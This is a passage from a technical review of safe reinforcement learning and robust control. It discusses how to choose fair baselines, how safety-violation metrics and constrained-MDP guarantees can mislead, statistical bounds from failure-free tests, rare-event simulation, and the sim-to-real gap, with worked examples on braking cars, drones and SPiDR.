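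In a separate test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its permitted region, so it could not track the path perfectly without breaking the limits. GP-MPC kept to the limits, while a linear predictive controller with the overestimated parameters did so less well. This result favours the uncertainty-aware controller but doesn't show how much its margin helped, because GP-MPC also had a nonlinear model and had learned from data. Either advantage could explain much of the difference.

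PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that don't use a model of the dynamics, took about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the performance GP-MPC had before it learned anything. GP-MPC reached its best performance with at most a tenth as much data as they used. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the prior model, which PPO and SAC did not have.

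The last test changed the length of the pole. PPO became more robust when it trained with random pole lengths. RAP, which trains against an adversary pushing on the cart, was robust to noise in the actions but less so to a wrong pole length. LQR and GP-MPC appeared less affected by the length than the model-free policies, which suggests that an inexact model can be more useful than no model.

### Changed dynamics in two benchmarks from 2026

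In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies in Safety Gymnasium after changing the simulator. They had trained the policies in the unchanged simulator with PPO, a similar algorithm called TRPO, and the Lagrangian version of each. None of the four policies accounts for model error. In the car navigation task, they ran each policy for 10,000 episodes per setting and counted an episode as unsafe if its cost exceeded 100. They had trained the Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25.

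| Change to the simulator | PPO | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 19.7% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Mass and friction each up to 25% off | 18.2–21.6% | 17.4–21.9% | 3.7–4.4% | 2.7–3.5% |
| Actions delayed by 5 steps | 12.4% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Mild change of layout | 90.9% | 94.6% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Hard change of layout | 68.3% | 67.4% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

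Changing the mass and friction by 25% hardly affected safety, and delaying the actions even made PPO and TRPO safer. If an uncertainty-aware method beat PPO-Lagrangian under these changes of mass, the reason could not be that it handled the wrong mass better, because the wrong mass did PPO-Lagrangian almost no harm. Moving the hazards had a huge effect on PPO and TRPO, which have no cost constraint. The "mild" change was more dangerous for them than the "hard" one, so the difficulty of a change needs to be measured rather than assumed from its label.

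*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares many more methods, including some designed for robustness. Its largest test covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered settings, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per setting. It measures return on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 is a good reference policy. On average, the robust methods beat the standard ones by 10.3 points under the smallest changes and 5.1 points under the largest.

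They also tested safety on a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer without pushing its joints too close to their limits. The cost budget was 20 per episode. Each of the 14 test settings moved one factor beyond its training range. For example, the cabinet's mass varied by up to 20% in training and by 40% in testing. They trained each method three times and ran each resulting policy for 128 episodes per setting.

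SPiDR and PPO with domain randomization both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomization never did. Both methods train on randomized simulators, but only SPiDR trains with a cost budget and adds a penalty to the cost where the simulators predict different next states.

Some or even all of the gap between 0% and 84% could come from the cost budget rather than from modelling uncertainty. Plain domain randomization had no cost constraint, so nothing in its training encouraged it to protect the joints. Separating the two effects would require training SPiDR with the same budget and simulators but a disagreement penalty of zero. Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

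### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What differs from the uncertainty-aware method | What a win against it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same method with its uncertainty term removed | only the uncertainty term | modelling uncertainty helps |
| Training on one nominal simulator | the range of training models, and often the algorithm | the whole method copes better with change |
| Domain randomization | how the method uses the range of models, and often the algorithm | the method offers more than varied training |
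| A different algorithm, such as PPO-Lagrangian | the learning rule, the model, often the data, and the uncertainty term | one complete package works better than another |
| A classical controller with a hand-tuned margin | the design method and the source of the margin | the method beats a simple alternative |

Only the first kind of baseline isolates the effect of modelling uncertainty. The version of SBSRL that constrained only the mean model is an example. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the baselines for Dyna-SAuR, belongs in the fourth row. The other baselines are still useful because someone choosing a controller for a robot needs to know which complete method works best, whatever the reason.

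Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing each robust method with both the average score of all six standard algorithms and the score of the algorithm it extends. One group of three methods, which train on futures generated by a learned model, beat the average by 9.8 points. But all three extend IQL, an algorithm that is itself better than average. Their gain over IQL was only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so about three quarters of the apparent benefit came from the choice of IQL. For methods that alter the simulator during training, the gain shrank less, from 9.6 points to 6.6.

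Removing the uncertainty term has a drawback of its own, because it usually removes all the caution as well. Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s on two kinds of road. On asphalt, the estimated braking is 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25. On gravel, it is 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1. The aware controller plans for braking two standard deviations below each estimate:

| | Asphalt | Gravel |
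|---|---|---|
| Braking distance, no uncertainty term | 12.0 m | 14.4 m |
| Braking distance, aware controller | 13.1 m | 24.0 m |
| Braking distance, fixed margin of 9.6 m | 21.6 m | 24.0 m |

Without the uncertainty term, the car has a 50% chance of crashing on either road, compared with 2.3% for the uncertainty-aware controller. But a fixed margin of 9.6 m is just as safe as the uncertainty-aware controller on gravel and safer on asphalt. The benefit of modelling uncertainty over that baseline is that the car can brake 8.5 m later on asphalt. If both roads had the same estimate and standard deviation, there would be no benefit at this speed, because one fixed margin would suit both.

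A study that includes both baselines can therefore separate the value of being cautious from the value of knowing where caution is needed.

### Equal knowledge, tuning and computing

Even the right baseline can lose unfairly if it starts with less prior knowledge or a worse policy than the new method. GP-MPC began with a physical model and PPO with none, so the difference in how much data they used is little evidence of which learning method is better. PPO could have had the same knowledge if it had first trained in a simulator with the same wrong parameters. Similarly, if the new method begins with a safe policy and the baseline with random actions, the baseline's early crashes mainly show the value of that safe policy.

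Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when the two are equally good. Suppose violation rates across training runs are normally distributed with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, whatever settings the researchers choose. If they try 20 settings of the new method and publish the best run, its rate will average about 6.3%, while a baseline with a single run will average 10%. The new method will seem to prevent more than a third of violations, although the two are equally safe. Retraining with the chosen settings and new random seeds would bring its average rate back to 10%. Yuan and colleagues state that finding the best settings was beyond the scope of their comparison, and note that larger batches of data make PPO's learning more stable.

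Computation is harder to equalise because there are several ways to measure it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, PPO took 0.8 hours to train on two million steps of Walker2d, while SAC took 1.6 hours for one million. Most PPO-based methods trained for two million steps, but two that train against an adversary had about five million. Chen and colleagues kept those two methods' original settings, and the original papers had used the same unequal budgets. Some of the two methods' gain over PPO may therefore come from longer training.

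Computation during operation also affects whether a comparison is fair. Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC at a lower control frequency to save time, and they think this may have made it more sensitive to noise in the actions.

### Test dynamics inside and outside the assumed range

An uncertainty-aware method is designed for an assumed range of models. Tests inside that range check whether it performs as claimed, but a study that tests only there favors the method over a baseline that wasn't designed for that range. Tests outside the range show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

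Some recent studies test controllers both inside and outside the range of conditions covered in training. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a simulated walker from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values, and treats 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. In their walker tests, Chen and colleagues trained the domain randomization controller with gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Their smallest test changes are at the edges of this range, and their largest are at 0.6 and 1.4.

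A useful test changes the system enough to harm the nominal controller without making the task impossible. With mass off by 25%, the navigation policies hardly got worse, so a robust method had little to improve. *GEM* (2026), a study of learning from recorded data, reports that changing the robot's mass drove every method's score close to zero on a set of maze tasks, and rightly calls that test uninformative.

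The direction of the error also matters. In the one-number LQR example, an underestimate of a made the system unstable, while an equally large overestimate only raised the average cost. A study could make certainty equivalence look hopeless or only somewhat worse by choosing the sign of the error. Yuan and colleagues tried only an overestimated model in their main tests. A fairer comparison would draw errors in both directions, with sizes typical of real measurements.

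Real machines also differ from their models in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues tested the Hopper with changed masses, friction and motor strength, combined with pushes, noise and delays, using ranges taken from the training of a real humanoid robot. The combination was worse than any single change, and two of the best robust methods fell below half their normal score. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) warns of "false confidence" when people trust a probabilistic guarantee outside its assumptions. It recommends stress tests with larger changes, rare events and parameters chosen by an adversary.

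### Enough training runs

Reinforcement learning starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies. If one run in four produces an unsafe policy, an experiment with three runs has a 42% chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 24% with five runs and 6% with ten.

With few runs, a new method can also look better than the old one by chance. If two methods are equally good and each has three runs, all three runs of the new method will beat all three of the old one in 1 out of 20 experiments. With five runs each, that happens in 1 out of 252.

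More test episodes can't replace training runs. GS and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per setting, enough to estimate one policy's failure rate to within about a percentage point, but they trained each algorithm only once per task. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded the budget in 80% of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in none, although both had the same cost limit and multiplier settings. The two policies certainly differ, but with one run each, we can't tell whether the algorithm or the random seed caused the difference.

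### The case for a well-tuned agnostic baseline

Engineers rarely use a nominal controller with no margin. They add one, test the machine and adjust the controller, so a comparison with an untuned controller exaggerates what they would gain from a new method. The evidence so far suggests that a tuned nominal controller could be a strong baseline. An LQR designed from a badly wrong model still stabilised the cart-pole, and a small fixed margin might have prevented most of the violations in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

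One objection is that a hand-tuned margin isn't uncertainty-agnostic, because whoever tunes it learns how wrong the model is by watching the controller fail. If they tune it on the same altered machines used in the final test, the baseline benefits from information that the uncertainty-aware method lacks. Getting that information on a real robot would also require crashing the robot.

Researchers can tune both controllers on one set of altered simulators, with the same number of trials, and compare them on another. They should also try several safety margins for each controller, because a wider margin nearly always improves safety but lowers performance. If the uncertainty-aware controller earns more reward than the fixed-margin controller at the same violation rate, its estimate of model error has improved performance beyond what tuning alone achieved.

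## What do safety violation metrics measure, and what do they miss?

Comparing two controllers at the same violation rate only works if both studies count violations the same way, and researchers often don't. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the share of test episodes that contain a violation, while *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the share of training episodes that do. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines collision rate as collisions per time step, averaged over episodes. By this definition, a robot that hits a shelf once in 100 steps has a collision rate of 1%, which drops to 0.1% if the robot then stands still for another 900 steps.

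### What each metric can test

Suppose researchers record N episodes of T steps each. At each step, v is 1 if the state is outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and e is the distance by which the state is outside. C is the total cost of an episode.

| Metric | Formula | Promise it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | sum of C over episodes / N | expected cost stays within a budget |
| Share of steps in violation | sum of v over all steps / (N T) | average risk per step stays low |
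| Share of episodes with any violation | episodes with v = 1 at some step / N | a whole run is probably safe |
| Failures during training | number of failures in all training episodes | learning itself is safe |
| Largest excursion | maximum of e over all steps | limits hold in every case |
| Time to failure | first t with v = 1 | the system stays safe for a stated time |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of C over the worst 5% of episodes | even bad runs have limited cost |
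| Filter intervention rate | share of steps where the filter changes the action | none by itself |

The share of steps in violation can be low even when one moment is very dangerous. If a drone clips a doorway in half of its 100-step runs, and each clip lasts one step, the share is only 0.5%. But the risk at the doorway is 50%, so the drone breaks any chance constraint that limits the risk at each step to less than that.

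Mean cost can also test a claim that a controller never violates safety constraints. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that if costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means the controller almost surely never enters an unsafe state. A single positive cost in a test would disprove the claim.

Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls, which distorts metrics that count unsafe steps. A fall then counts as 1 unsafe step, while a robot that leans slightly too far for 50 steps and recovers counts as 50. Time to failure is hard to estimate because most runs of a good controller end without a failure. Suppose nine runs last the full 1,000 steps and a tenth run fails at step 200. Averaging only the failed runs gives 200 steps. If the risk of failure is constant, a better estimate is the total running time divided by the number of failures, which is 9,200 steps.

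A filter may intervene rarely because the policy it supervises is already safe, or because the filter misses dangerous actions. In the drone experiments with predictive filters, XMPSC changed far fewer actions than UPSi and had more violations.

### A hundred taps or one crash

Suppose a safety metric records the total energy of the collisions in each episode, in joules. Robot A taps a shelf with 1 J in each of 100 episodes. Robot B has no collisions in 99 episodes and one 100 J collision in the remaining episode.

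| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 1 J | 1 J |
| Episodes with a collision | 100% | 1% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 1 J | 20 J |
| Largest collision | 1 J | 100 J |

Both robots meet a budget of 1 J. The share of episodes with a collision is a hundred times higher for Robot A, but the largest collision is a hundred times stronger for Robot B. Robot B is therefore the dangerous one for a shelf that can take any number of taps but breaks at 50 J.

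A short test would probably also give the wrong mean for Robot B. If each episode has a 1% chance of such a crash, 50 episodes have a 61% chance of containing none, which would make the measured mean zero. Conditional value at risk is also unreliable in short tests, because the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five episodes.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also reports the average excess over the budget among the episodes that exceeded it. This average can rise when a controller improves. If nine episodes are over budget by 1 and another by 11, the average is 2. If further training eliminates the nine smaller violations, the average becomes 11. Dividing the total excess by the number of all episodes, including those within budget, avoids this.

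### When a cautious episode pays for an unsafe one

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring safety during training by the average cost over the whole of training, so that the measure covers everything the learner did, not just separate test episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, and each episode has a cost of 45 in the first half of training and 5 in the second. The average is exactly 25, although half of the episodes were 20 over budget. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, instead averages only the overshoot and divides it by the budget, which gives 0.4 here.

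Theorists face the same choice when they add up violations over K training episodes. If C(π) is now the expected cost of the policy used in an episode and d is the budget, the two possible totals are

signed total = sum of ( C(π) − d )

positive total = sum of max( 0, C(π) − d )

If one episode goes over budget by 20 and another stays under by 20, together they add 0 to the signed total and 20 to the positive total. After a thousand such pairs, the signed total is still 0, but the positive total is 20,000.

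Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew attention to these "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They proved that total violation over K episodes grows no faster than about √K for four algorithms, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. For the two algorithms that solve a linear program at every episode, the bound covers the positive total, which counts only violations. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, it covers only the signed total, in which episodes below the safety limit offset those above it. Many practical methods are Lagrangian, so the weaker guarantee is closer to common practice.

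*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that unsafe and overcautious periods also cancel out in experiments. The Lagrangian penalty can climb too high before the policy complies. The policy then becomes overcautious, the penalty falls, and the policy becomes unsafe again. On a random problem with five states and five actions, the standard method kept swinging between violating the constraint and satisfying it. Changing the learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size.

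Müller and colleagues damped the swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and shrinking the penalty slightly at each update. They proved that the positive total then grows no faster than about K^0.93 over K episodes, so halving the bound on the average violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In their simulations, with settings chosen by hand, the method did better than this bound.

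*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth of the bound on total violation over K episodes to about √K for an efficient method, so four times as many episodes are enough to halve the bound on average violation per episode. The method's penalty is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within budget, and a large fixed number otherwise. Setting that number requires knowing how far below budget the safest policy can stay.

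Even the positive total depends on expected costs, so an episode in which the policy crashes adds nothing to it if the policy's expected cost is within budget.

### "Zero violation"

The phrase "zero constraint violation" can refer to either total. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) proves zero violation for its algorithm, Triple-Q, but defines violation as the signed total. Triple-Q aims for a slightly stricter constraint than the real one, so that later episodes can make up for earlier violations. If 1,000 episodes are each over budget by 20 and the next 4,000 are each under by 5, the violation is zero by this definition. In a 2026 talk abstract, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, Wei describes the result as "violation-free learning".

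The theorem also applies only to extremely long training runs. For five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a safe policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin of 1, it requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses "zero violation" in a stricter sense, to mean that with high probability the expected cost is within budget in every episode. Vignola and colleagues prove the same for SBSRL. In the first episode, the algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret* explores so rarely that its expected cost would be within budget even if exploring always incurred the maximum cost.

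Cancellation can affect the finished controller too. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to a random mixture of all the policies from training. If half of those policies have a cost of 45 and half have a cost of 5, the mixture meets a budget of 25. Engineers normally deploy only the last policy, which may be one with a cost of 45. Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the last policy of a modified algorithm, but halving the permitted error takes about 11 times as much computation.

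### Severity and near misses

A binary count treats all violations alike. In the braking example, the car could hit the wall at 4.9 or 6.9 m/s, depending on how weak its brakes were, and either impact would count as one crash. For a 1,000 kg car, the impact energies are 12 kJ and 24 kJ, so a cost based on kinetic energy would be twice as high for the faster crash. Vignola and colleagues used this kind of cost for their race car. Its weakness is that it sums the energies, so fifteen 1 J taps count the same as one 15 J collision.

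Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure severity for robot arms whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. With a contact limit of 200 N, a binary check gives the same result for 201 N and 500 N. They therefore also score each violation by

severity = min( 1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit) )

and keep the worst score in each episode. They set the severe level for contact at 400 N, so 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5 and 500 N scores 1. A contact of 5,000 N would also score 1. The same formula covers tilting, pushing objects aside and overloading joints, but Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

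Eighteen policies tested on tabletop tasks ranked differently by the frequency of safety violations than by their severity. OpenVLA-7B had the smallest share of episodes in which the robot completed the task unsafely, at 10.8%, but the third-worst average severity. This was partly because many of its unsafe episodes also ended in task failure, and the 10.8% excludes those.

Near misses don't appear in a violation count at all. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) includes them for a cart-pole by averaging how far the pole's angle exceeds a chosen margin:

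risk severity = average over steps of max( 0, |angle| − margin )

Suppose the safety limit is 12° and the margin is 8°. A pole that stays at 11° never breaks the limit but scores 3. A pole that stays upright except for one step at 13° breaks the limit but scores only 0.05 over 100 steps. The formula is therefore useful alongside a violation count but can't replace one.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns a cost to each type of failure, with the highest costs for near misses and collisions, and measures how much of the total cost a warning system catches. If nine failures cost 1 each and a collision costs 10, a system that detects everything except the collision catches 90% of failures but only 47% of the cost, and the second figure would change if the assigned costs did.

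### Exposure, inactivity and unlisted harms

A physical measure of severity still doesn't account for who was in danger. A delivery robot can leave its lane at the same speed, by the same distance and with the same safety cost in an empty car park as outside a school. Researchers could record how many people were within the robot's reach at each violation, but only if the test includes people or a realistic model of where they would be.

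Fan and colleagues' test scenes contain no people. Their limits cover things such as contact forces and dropped objects, but not closeness to people, heat or actual spills. A robot that put a hot pan next to a child could get a perfect score. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object more generally that hand-written costs leave out some harms. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to another. This helps with harms that people recognise, but designers still need examples that show those harms.

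Low safety cost can also mean that the agent did very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added signals from an image-and-text model to a Lagrangian driving policy. On the hardest simulated roads, catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% of episodes. But 28.6% of the new policy's episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for the original, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from cars that barely drove.

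*SafeManip* (2026) measures coverage, or how much of the task the robot attempted, to check whether it avoided violations only by doing less. For example, a robot arm that stops before reaching a glass cannot drop it, but its low coverage shows that it stopped early.

### What a clean record proves

If a controller fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean record is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

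upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the approximation 3/n, which is accurate for about 20 or more episodes. Other methods give slightly different figures. For example, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports a two-sided interval of 0 to 28% for no successes in ten trials, and the same interval applies to no failures in ten trials.

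When there are failures, GS and colleagues use the exact binomial upper bound, which is the failure probability at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that few or fewer failures. One failure in 100 episodes gives an upper bound of 4.7%. To show a failure rate of at most 1%, engineers need 299 episodes if none fail and 473 if one does.

Evaluators have to choose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose they plan 299, see one failure and extend the test to 473. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

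Comparing two controllers takes even more data. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 episodes per controller.

All these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, or take place during one continuous period of operation. Trials may also share a training run. If ten training runs each produce a policy that completes 30 episodes without failure, and every policy either always fails or never does, the 300 episodes amount to only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the chance that training produces a bad policy is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

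### Simulating rare failures

Showing that failures occur in at most one in a million episodes would take about three million clean episodes. Rare-event simulation reduces the number by making failures more common in the simulator and correcting for the change. In importance sampling, engineers replace the real probability distribution p of an uncertain quantity with a more dangerous one, q. They then give each simulated failure a weight:

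failure probability ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(a)/q(a) over the failed runs

Suppose the car from the braking example starts braking 36 m from the wall at 12 m/s. It crashes only if its true braking strength is below 2 m/s². If braking strength has a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the probability of a crash is about 1 in 32,000. If engineers instead draw braking strengths from a distribution centred on 2 m/s², half of the simulated cars crash. Each simulated crash then counts as at most about 1/3,000 of a crash, because such weak brakes are much rarer in reality than in the simulation. A thousand of these runs estimate the crash probability with a typical error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about seven million runs for the same precision.

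In another method, called splitting, engineers divide the path to a failure into stages. Suppose a drone comes within 1 m of a wall in 1% of runs. In new runs started from those states, it comes within 10 cm 1% of the time, and from there it hits the wall 1% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated crash probability of one in a million. With 10,000 runs per stage, the estimate's typical error is roughly 17%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 30 million runs to be as accurate.

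Both methods need a simulator that is accurate in dangerous states, where engineers usually have the least data. They also need the correct probabilities for rare disturbances. If the standard deviation of the car's braking is actually 1.25, the crash probability is about 1 in 1,500, roughly 22 times the estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct the error caused by using the wrong standard deviation.

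The engineers must also anticipate how failures happen. If they make weak brakes more common in a simulation, they still learn nothing about a faulty distance sensor. Splitting by distance to the wall can miss a drone that falls because its motor stops in open air. An estimate can have a narrow error range even when it leaves out a type of failure.

### The figures a study should report

A percentage alone isn't enough to calculate any of these bounds, so *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) asks researchers to state the number of evaluations as well. A study of a safe controller should report at least the following, for every controller it compares:

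| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Training runs, test episodes per run and steps per episode | 5 runs, 200 episodes, 1,000 steps |
| Test episodes with any violation, for each training run | 0, 0, 1, 0 and 14 |
| Mean episode cost, the budget and the mean of the worst 5% | 6, 10 and 48 |
| Largest violation in physical units | wall contact at 3.1 m/s |
| All failures during training, including initial data collection | 37 |
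| Tasks completed and, if there is a filter, actions it changed | 91% and 12% |

In this example, the overall violation rate is 1.5%, but 14 of the 15 violations came from one policy, which was unsafe in 7% of its episodes. Each of the three policies without a violation still has an upper bound of 1.5% on its violation rate.

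## Do safety results from simulation hold on real robots?

Three hundred simulated episodes without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the simulated robot's failure rate. This bound doesn't apply to the real robot unless the two behave alike. The difference in their behavior is called the sim-to-real gap.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong parameters, such as a mass or a friction value. The other causes are harder to correct. A simulator may leave out some physics, such as tyre slip, or ignore the delay between a command and the motor's response. Real sensors are also noisy and often can't measure the whole state. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (2026) describes a racing controller for the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle robot, that had only state estimates from onboard sensors. Earlier simulated tests of the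 same algorithm had used exact states.

Contact is especially difficult to simulate. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), He and Xu point out that contact forces change very fast and depend on surface details that no standard robot description file records. They cite a robot arm that learned to handle cloth in a simulator with randomized physics and images. The real arm succeeded in about 90% of attempts at the easiest task, but only 40% at folding the cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging it up.

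Domain randomization deals with wrong simulator parameters by training on a range of values. This works if some value in the range makes the simulator behave like the real robot. If the simulator omits a physical effect, there may be no such value.

Suppose a car's brakes slow it at 6 m/s² but respond 0.2 seconds late, and the simulator omits this delay. Engineers measure a stopping distance of 14.4 m from 12 m/s and set the simulated brakes to 5 m/s², which gives exactly that distance.

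| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated distance at 5 m/s² | Simulated braking that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.73 m | 0.40 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 4 m/s | 2.13 m | 1.60 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 14.4 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 24 m/s | 52.8 m | 57.6 m | 5.5 m/s² |

The simulator predicts the correct stopping distance at 12 m/s, overestimates it at 24 m/s and dangerously underestimates it at parking speeds. Randomizing the simulated brakes between 3.8 and 5.5 m/s² would still not account for the stopping distance at 2 m/s, and the slower the car, the weaker the simulated brakes would have to be. A policy that planned for 3.8 m/s² at every speed would start braking about 76 m from a wall at 24 m/s, when 53 m is enough. Adding the delay to the simulator would solve both problems.

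*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a simulated race car. Policies trained in a simulator without tyre forces exceeded the safety budget when tested in one that had them. They still exceeded it after the researchers widened the training range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. In a 2018 project with a real four-legged robot, described by He and Xu, randomizing the dynamics wasn't enough either. The policy transferred only after the engineers had improved the simulator's motor model and randomized what was still uncertain.

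### Accurate simulators and a broken budget

Small errors can also push a robot over its cost budget. A three-state example from As and colleagues proves this. A robot at a junction chooses once between two routes. Either route may lead to a risky zone, where the robot earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a quiet zone with neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, ending up in the risky zone incurs a total discounted cost of 9, against a budget of 4.95.

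| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the risky zone, bold route | 55% | 60% |
| Chance of the risky zone, careful route | 50% | 55% |
| Expected cost, bold route | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Expected cost, careful route | 4.50 | 4.95 |

In this example, every simulator is within five percentage points of reality. Domain randomization picks the bold route because it earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On the real robot, that route exceeds the budget, at 5.40. The only policy that meets the budget there always takes the careful route. The same failure occurs with any simulator error, however small, because an optimiser that gains reward by taking risks will use the whole budget and leave no margin for the error.

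### From a bound on real cost to a penalty

SPiDR, one of the methods in the drawer-opening test, changes the cost so that the optimiser has to leave room. It starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy π:

real cost ≤ average cost in the simulators + ( γL / (1 − γ) ) × average D

D is the distance between the next state in simulation and in reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. If the next state is random, D uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. L is an upper bound on how much the expected future cost changes per unit of distance between states. If each simulated step is off by 1 cm, L is 2 per metre and γ is 0.99, the last term is 1.98. A policy with a cost budget of 10 would then need a cost of at most 8.02 in simulation.

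Subtracting a fixed amount from the budget applies the same safety margin in every state. SPiDR instead adds a penalty for model error to the cost of the step where the error arises. As a precaution, it uses the largest D of any simulator. In the junction example, D is 0.05 and L is 10, so the bound gives a penalty of γLD = 0.45 on the first step. The careful route now has a cost of 4.95 in simulation and the bold route 5.40, so training selects the careful route. The paper's formula also multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − γ), which is safe but more cautious than the bound requires.

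Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement between n simulators that receive the same state and action:

v(x, u) = sum, over the state variables, of the variance of the n predicted next values

penalised cost = c(x, u) + λ v(x, u)

Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s, and full braking slows it by 5, 6 and 7 m/s² in three simulators. After a tenth of a second, the simulators predict speeds of 11.5, 11.4 and 11.3 m/s, which have a variance of 0.0067. At half force, the variance is a quarter of that. Multiplying by λ = 60 gives penalties of 0.4 for full braking and 0.1 for half force, which favors braking early and gently. On a simulated cart-pole, As and colleagues saw the same tendency, with disagreement generally growing with the size of the action. Disagreement was highest when the pole was almost upright, where a small error decides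 which way it falls.

The whole algorithm is:

1. Draw a large number of simulators from the chosen range of parameters.
2. Run the policy in all of them in parallel.
3. At every step, give the current state and action to n further simulators and compute v.
4. Add λv to the recorded cost.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it maximises average reward while keeping the average penalised cost within budget.

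Only the third and fourth steps are new compared with ordinary domain randomization. In tests on three simulated robots, eight extra simulators were enough to stay within budget, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training.

### What the guarantee assumes

By the main theorem, if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term for every state and action, the penalised cost in simulation can't be lower than the real cost. Any policy that meets the budget in training then also meets it on the robot. The theorem also requires that L exists and that at least one policy satisfies the stricter budget.

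It is harder to show that λv is large enough. As and colleagues prove that disagreement, plus some correction terms, bounds the true error with high probability under these conditions:

- The real dynamics are close to the mixture of all the simulators, and so is each simulator. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce an outcome that no simulator ever produces.
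- The state stays within a bounded region.
- The predicted next states always differ by some minimum amount, so v never falls to zero. A large enough λ can then cover the correction terms too.

The first condition excludes many cases where the simulator leaves out physics that affects the real robot. For example, the proof doesn't apply if a real car can skid sideways and no simulated car can. The proof's constants also grow with the number of possible states, so it suits a finite list of states better than a robot's continuous positions and speeds.

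The junction example shows how the substitute can fail. Its simulators are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal the error they share. The variance v is positive only because the next state is random, and it is slightly higher for the careful route (0.25) than for the bold one (0.2475). Setting λ to 1.8 would still lead to the right choice, but finding that value requires already knowing the error.

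### Six simulated tasks and two real robots

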